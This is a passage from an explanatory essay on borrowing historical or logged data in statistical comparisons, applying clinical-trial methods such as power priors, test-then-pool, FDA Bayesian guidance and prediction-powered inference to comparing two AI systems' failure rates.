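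The simplest dynamic method is test-then-pool. The analyst tests whether the log and the trial's A arm have the same rate, pools them if the test finds no conflict, and otherwise discards the log. Kotecha and colleagues include a version that tests at the 20% level, which rejects outside data fairly readily. In the running example, the gap of 0.4 points has a p-value of about 0.25, so the analyst would pool all 50,000 conversations even at this level.

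With a bias of 0.4 points and no difference between the systems, test-then-pool has a false-positive rate of about 14%, compared with 20% for full pooling. Its rate peaks at roughly 16% when the bias is near 0.6 points, then falls as the test detects the conflict more often. Dynamic methods therefore do worst with moderate biases, which are large enough to distort the result but often go undetected.

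Huang, Lee and He (2026) make two criticisms of dynamic borrowing in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, drawing on Galwey (2017) and other sources. The first is that strict control of false positives removes nearly all of the extra power that justified the borrowing. The second is that these methods reduce all disagreement to one or a few numbers, such as a0 or tau, and so can't separate a different mix of cases from a different outcome within the same kind of case. The company could correct for a different mix of cases by reweighting the log, but not for a different outcome within the same kind of case.

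Huang and colleagues propose a neural network trained on simulated pairs of datasets with different kinds of mismatch. In their harder simulations, its bias was up to five times smaller than the best standard method's, and its false-positive rate stayed close to the intended level. However, the network can learn only the kinds of mismatch that its designers simulate.

### Why strict error control rules out a gain in power

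*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves that, under common conditions, no borrowing method can increase power while strictly controlling false positives.

The log's counts are already fixed when the company analyses its trial, so any borrowing method amounts to a list of trial results that would lead the company to declare a difference. That list is a test that uses only the trial's data. If it keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% for every possible true rate, it can't be more powerful than the best trial-only test that meets the same limit.

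Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of a drug in 40 children, meant to show that the response rate exceeds 20%. An earlier trial found 12 responses in 40 adults. Without borrowing, the children's trial succeeds if at least 13 children respond, which gives a false-positive rate of 4.3%. The table shows how several borrowing methods change that requirement, and how strict each method has to become to bring it back to 13.

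| Method | Responses needed at the usual threshold | Threshold that restores 13 |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 95% probability (unchanged) |
| Power prior, a0 = 0.5 | 12 | 97% |
| Power prior, a0 estimated from the data | 11 | 99% |
| Robust mixture prior | 12 | 98% |
| Hierarchical model | 12 | 97% |
| Test-then-pool | 11 | Significance level of 2% instead of 5% |

Requiring 12 responses gives a false-positive rate of 8.8%, and requiring 11 gives about 16%. With the stricter thresholds, every method is equivalent to the original test, so the adult data no longer affect the decision.

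The theorem applies only when there is a uniformly most powerful test, which is at least as powerful as any other test with the same false-positive rate, whatever the true effect. Such tests exist for many one-sided questions about a single rate. For a comparison of two failure rates, as in the running example, no test is uniformly most powerful overall, but there is one that is most powerful among unbiased tests, which are at least as likely to declare a difference when there is one as when there isn't. In this case, the theorem implies that borrowing either raises the false-positive rate above its limit or makes the test biased.

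It also treats the outside data as fixed. If the log were a new random sample from the same distribution as the trial, borrowing could add power without extra false positives, but the log would then effectively be part of the trial.

*How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) considers trials that test one drug in several diseases at once. These trials have no uniformly most powerful test, meaning that no single test is best for every pattern of effects, so borrowing between the diseases can add power for the patterns that matter most. An evaluation that covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour has a similar structure. But the paper warns that most borrowing methods don't control false positives, and suggests that a method designed for multiple tests may be better when strict control matters.

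Suppose a company has logs of both A and B. If it gives the logs the same weight relative to the trial in both arms, the false-positive rate no longer depends on A's true rate, as Calderazzo and colleagues show. The company can then calculate the false-positive rate in advance, but it may still be very high. In the routing example, where two identical systems differed by 1.0 point in the logs, a company that fully pooled the logs with the trial would declare a difference almost every time.

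### The Bayesian reply

Strict control means limiting false positives for every possible bias, even those nobody considers plausible. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) calls this an extreme setting in which borrowing becomes useless. A Bayesian would say that a company with good evidence about its log has no reason to adopt strict control, and should instead ask how often it would be wrong on average over the biases it considers plausible.

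In the running example, borrowing does well by that standard. Suppose the gaps between the company's logs and its trials follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the company sets tau to 0.2. Averaged over those gaps, the false-positive rate is exactly 5%, and the power for a true difference of 0.6 points is 26%, compared with 20% for the trial alone. Without the log, the company would need about 1,400 conversations per arm, instead of 1,000, to reach 26% power.

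But this depends on tau being right. If the real standard deviation of the gaps were 0.4 points, the average false-positive rate would be about 10% with tau set to 0.2 and about 20% with full pooling. The disagreement about error rates therefore depends on how strong the evidence for tau is.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues don't oppose borrowing. They write that the main question is whether to trust the prior information, since only one true rate produces the data. They also point out that regulators have sometimes accepted the risk. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed historical controls in certain epilepsy trials, even though the false-positive rate could in principle reach 100%.

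Some researchers accept the risk openly. The paper *Bayesian methods* describes the planned analysis of TIGRIS, a trial of a sepsis treatment, which uses an informative prior from an earlier trial, EUPHRATES. It acknowledges that the false-positive rate will exceed 5% if the treatment has no effect, and explains that a stricter threshold would cancel the power gained from the prior. Readers can then decide whether they find the earlier trial convincing.

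### Capping the inflation

As a compromise between strict control of the false-positive rate and full trust in the prior, a company can limit how far the rate may rise. *Large Sample Inference* examines one approach, controlling the rate only for biases up to a stated size. In the running example, setting tau to 0.2 points already does this for biases up to about that size.

Calderazzo and colleagues propose a direct cap. For any observed rate in A's arm, they work out which significance level in the ordinary trial-only test would lead to the same decision as the borrowing analysis. If that level is above the cap, they use the cap instead. The false-positive rate can then never exceed the cap, whatever the log's bias. (They also set a lower bound on the level, to limit the loss of power when the log errs in the other direction.)

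In the running example, fully pooling the log with the trial is equivalent to testing the trial alone at a one-sided level of about 21%, instead of the usual 2.5%. With tau at 0.2 points, the equivalent level is about 14%. The trial's one-sided p-value is 0.13, so if this level were capped below 13%, the company could not conclude that B is worse.

A committee comfortable with a level of 14% could also adopt it openly and leave out the log. Calderazzo and colleagues note that a threshold implies how much worse one error is than the other. A level of 2.5% implies that wrongly blocking a good model is 39 times as bad as wrongly releasing a worse one, which few safety teams would endorse. If it were 5 times as bad, the threshold would be about 17%, and the trial would count against B without any borrowing. The committee should settle how bad each error is before it turns to the log, because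 otherwise it could use a favourable log to loosen the standard without saying so.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance titled *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It is non-binding and applies only to those products, but it deals with the same problem that an AI evaluator faces.

In conventional trials, the FDA almost always expects a one-sided false-positive rate of at most 2.5%. The draft accepts that this may not be appropriate when a trial borrows information. A drug company can instead propose a criterion of the form

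Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the treatment effect, a the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c the required probability. The company in the running example could let d be the difference between B's and A's failure rates, with a = 0 and c = 97.5%. The trial alone gives a probability of about 86%, while borrowing with tau at 0.2 points gives almost exactly 97.5%.

If the FDA agrees that a trial doesn't have to meet the usual false-positive limit, the drug company has to assess the design by other measures, including the average power over a prior, the expected bias and mean squared error, and the probability that a positive conclusion is correct. The draft distinguishes the analysis prior, which is used in the final analysis, from design priors, which are used to generate the simulated trials. Some of the design priors should be pessimistic.

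In the running example, suppose half of all candidate models fail as often as A and the other half fail 0.6 points more often. The table shows how often a finding that B is worse would be correct.

| Analysis | Bias of the log | Findings against B that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | – | 89% |
| tau = 0.2 | Varies as the prior assumes | 91% |
| tau = 0.2 | 0.4 points | 84% |
| Full pooling | 0.4 points | 76% |

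In the draft, the FDA asks for strong justification of any informative prior, including its relevance to the new trial and how much it influences the result. The agency has most often received proposals to use such priors in children's medicine and rare diseases, where large trials are difficult, and it considers other areas case by case. In 2022, for example, it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection whose main trial formally incorporated data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. A deployment log is much weaker evidence than an earlier randomised trial.

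Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, emphasises that the draft allows Bayesian methods but also expects explicit success criteria, careful priors and an evaluation of the design in advance. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), who work at the drug company Amgen, argue in *Improving power in randomized controlled trials with time-to-event endpoints* that these demands greatly limit dynamic borrowing in trials meant to confirm that a drug works. They propose an alternative method in the same paper.

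### A protocol for borrowing

A company that still wants to use its log as a prior could proceed in four steps.

1. Fix the analysis before anyone sees the trial's results. The plan should name the log's dates and model version, the grader, any reweighting, the value of tau and the rule for deciding. The FDA's draft adds that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results of the outside data as well. This is difficult for a company that monitors its failure rate every day, but a team without access to those figures could set the prior.

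2. Simulate the whole analysis under several biases. They should include zero, the largest bias that the company considers plausible, and something worse. The simulations should also cover both directions of bias, and cases with and without a real difference between A and B. If the false-positive rate reaches 32% at a bias that the company can't rule out, it should increase tau before the trial begins.

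3. Report the estimate without borrowing next to the one with it. Zhu and colleagues describe the trial-only result as a valid benchmark, even when the trial is too small to be conclusive.

4. Find the point at which the conclusion changes. With a power prior, the interval first excluded zero at an a0 of about 0.036, or 1,800 borrowed conversations. The company can also express this tipping point as a bias, by shifting the borrowed estimate until its interval includes zero. For full pooling, that happens if the log understates A's rate in the trial by 0.17 points.

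A bias of 0.17 points is half the break-even value, so the log could improve the estimate's accuracy and still cause a false conclusion. If the tipping point had been 1 point, the committee could have worried much less about the exact choice of tau.

Asiaee and Pal's curve, which covers a range of limits on the bias, would serve the same purpose as a single tipping point and give the committee more detail.

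### Uses that protect the comparison

A log can also contribute to a trial without serving as a prior for A's failure rate. Four methods do this, each with its own assumption and guarantee.

| Method | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Prognostic score | Random assignment, and a score based only on information from before the system acts | The false-positive rate holds in large samples, even if the score is useless |
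| Prediction-powered inference | The conversations that people label are a random sample of those that the model labels | The confidence interval is valid in large samples, even if the model labels badly |
| Shrinkage estimator | At least three roughly normal estimates from the trial, with known standard errors | The expected total squared error is no higher than with the trial alone |
| Experimental grounding | The bias in the logged difference follows a simple pattern | The estimate approaches the true difference if the pattern is right |

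To use **prognostic scores**, the company first trains a model on the log to predict A's outcome from what it knows at the start of a task. It then calculates this prediction, the score, for every task in the trial, for A and B alike, and includes it as a covariate in the analysis. The comparison doesn't use the log's failure rate directly. Zhou and colleagues explain that randomisation controls the false-positive rate even if the log's users are completely different from the trial's, and that at worst the method doesn't improve precision. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency issued a qualification opinion on PROCOVA, one version of the method.

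The variance falls by roughly the squared correlation between the score and the outcome. If a model trained on logs predicted how long programming tasks take with a correlation of 0.6, the variance would fall by 36%, and a trial of 640 tasks would be as precise as an unadjusted trial of 1,000.

Rare failures are much harder to predict. A score that perfectly separated the trial's ordinary tasks (0.6% failure rate) from its agentic ones (2.6%) would reduce the variance by only 0.7%, equivalent to about seven extra conversations per arm. Even a score that placed every failure in the riskiest tenth of tasks would reduce it by only about 11%. Prognostic scores therefore suit studies of how much AI helps people, but they would add little precision in the running example.

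The guarantee also depends on the effect measure. Adding a covariate to a standard regression for hazard ratios changes the quantity that the regression estimates, even in a randomised trial. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the test statistic instead. A simple difference in failure rates doesn't have this problem.

**Prediction-powered inference.** Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 for cases where a model can label a large sample cheaply and people can label only a small one. For a failure rate, the estimate is

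(mean of the model's labels in the large sample) + (mean of human label − model label in the small sample)

The second term removes the model's average error. Suppose the company randomly assigns another 10,000 conversations to each system and labels them with only the automated grader. If the grader catches two thirds of failures and raises no false alarms, the standard error of A's rate falls from 0.34 to about 0.22 points. People would have to grade about 2,500 conversations to get the same precision.

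The extra conversations have to come from the same population as the ones that people graded. If the company used its ordinary log instead, the formula would not correct for differences in users and tasks, and the grader's average error might also differ between the two sets.

Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, apply a similar correction to a prior. They start with data generated by an AI model, adjust them to match a labelled sample, and only then use them as prior information. For an average, the bias that remains in the estimate is approximately

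γ/(1 + γ) × (error left after the correction)

where γ is the weight of the prior relative to the new data. If a corrected log were still off by 0.1 points and had the same weight as A's arm, the estimate would be off by 0.05 points. With ten times the weight, it would be off by 0.09. A larger labelled sample reduces the remaining error, so effort spent on labelling allows the company to borrow more heavily.

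**Shrinkage estimators.** These move the trial's estimates towards the log's by an amount that depends on how well the two agree overall. Green and Strawderman proposed an estimator of this kind in 1991. In a simple version, the trial has estimates y_j for k types of task, all with standard error s, and the log has estimates x_j. The combined estimate for each type is

x_j + (1 − (k − 2)s² / Σ(y_j − x_j)²) × (y_j − x_j)

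with the bracket set to zero if it is negative. Suppose there are ten types of task. If the squared gaps add up to 10s², about what chance alone would produce with a very precise log, each estimate moves 80% of the way to the log. If they add up to 40s², each moves 20% of the way.

The expected total squared error is never higher than with the trial alone, however biased the log is. This guarantee doesn't contradict the theorem about power, because it doesn't cover false positives. It applies only to the total, so the estimate for one type of task can get worse while the others improve. The method needs at least three types of task (k ≥ 3), so it doesn't work for a single overall rate. Splitting A's 12 failures among ten types would leave about one failure in each, far too few for the normal approximation. The method would suit a larger trial, or one with a continuous outcome such as time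 saved.

**Experimental grounding.** Kallus, Puli and Shalit proposed this method in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (2018) for observational data that cover both treatments. The company would first use its logs of A and B to estimate how the difference between A and B varies with the task. It would then compare these estimates with the trial's results and fit a simple correction, such as a linear function of task length.

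Suppose confounding adds 0.5 points to the logged difference on one-hour tasks and 1.0 point on two-hour tasks. If the trial covers only tasks of up to two hours, the fitted line implies a bias of 1.5 points at three hours, and the company can subtract that from the logged difference for three-hour tasks. The other three methods provide no information about tasks that the trial left out.

But the trial can't test whether the line continues beyond two hours. If a router sends every task over two and a half hours to B, the pattern would break and the corrected estimate would be wrong by an unknown amount. The trial also needs enough data to estimate how the bias changes with task length, which is far more than it needs to estimate one overall difference. With 12 failures from A and 18 from B, the company couldn't fit a useful line.
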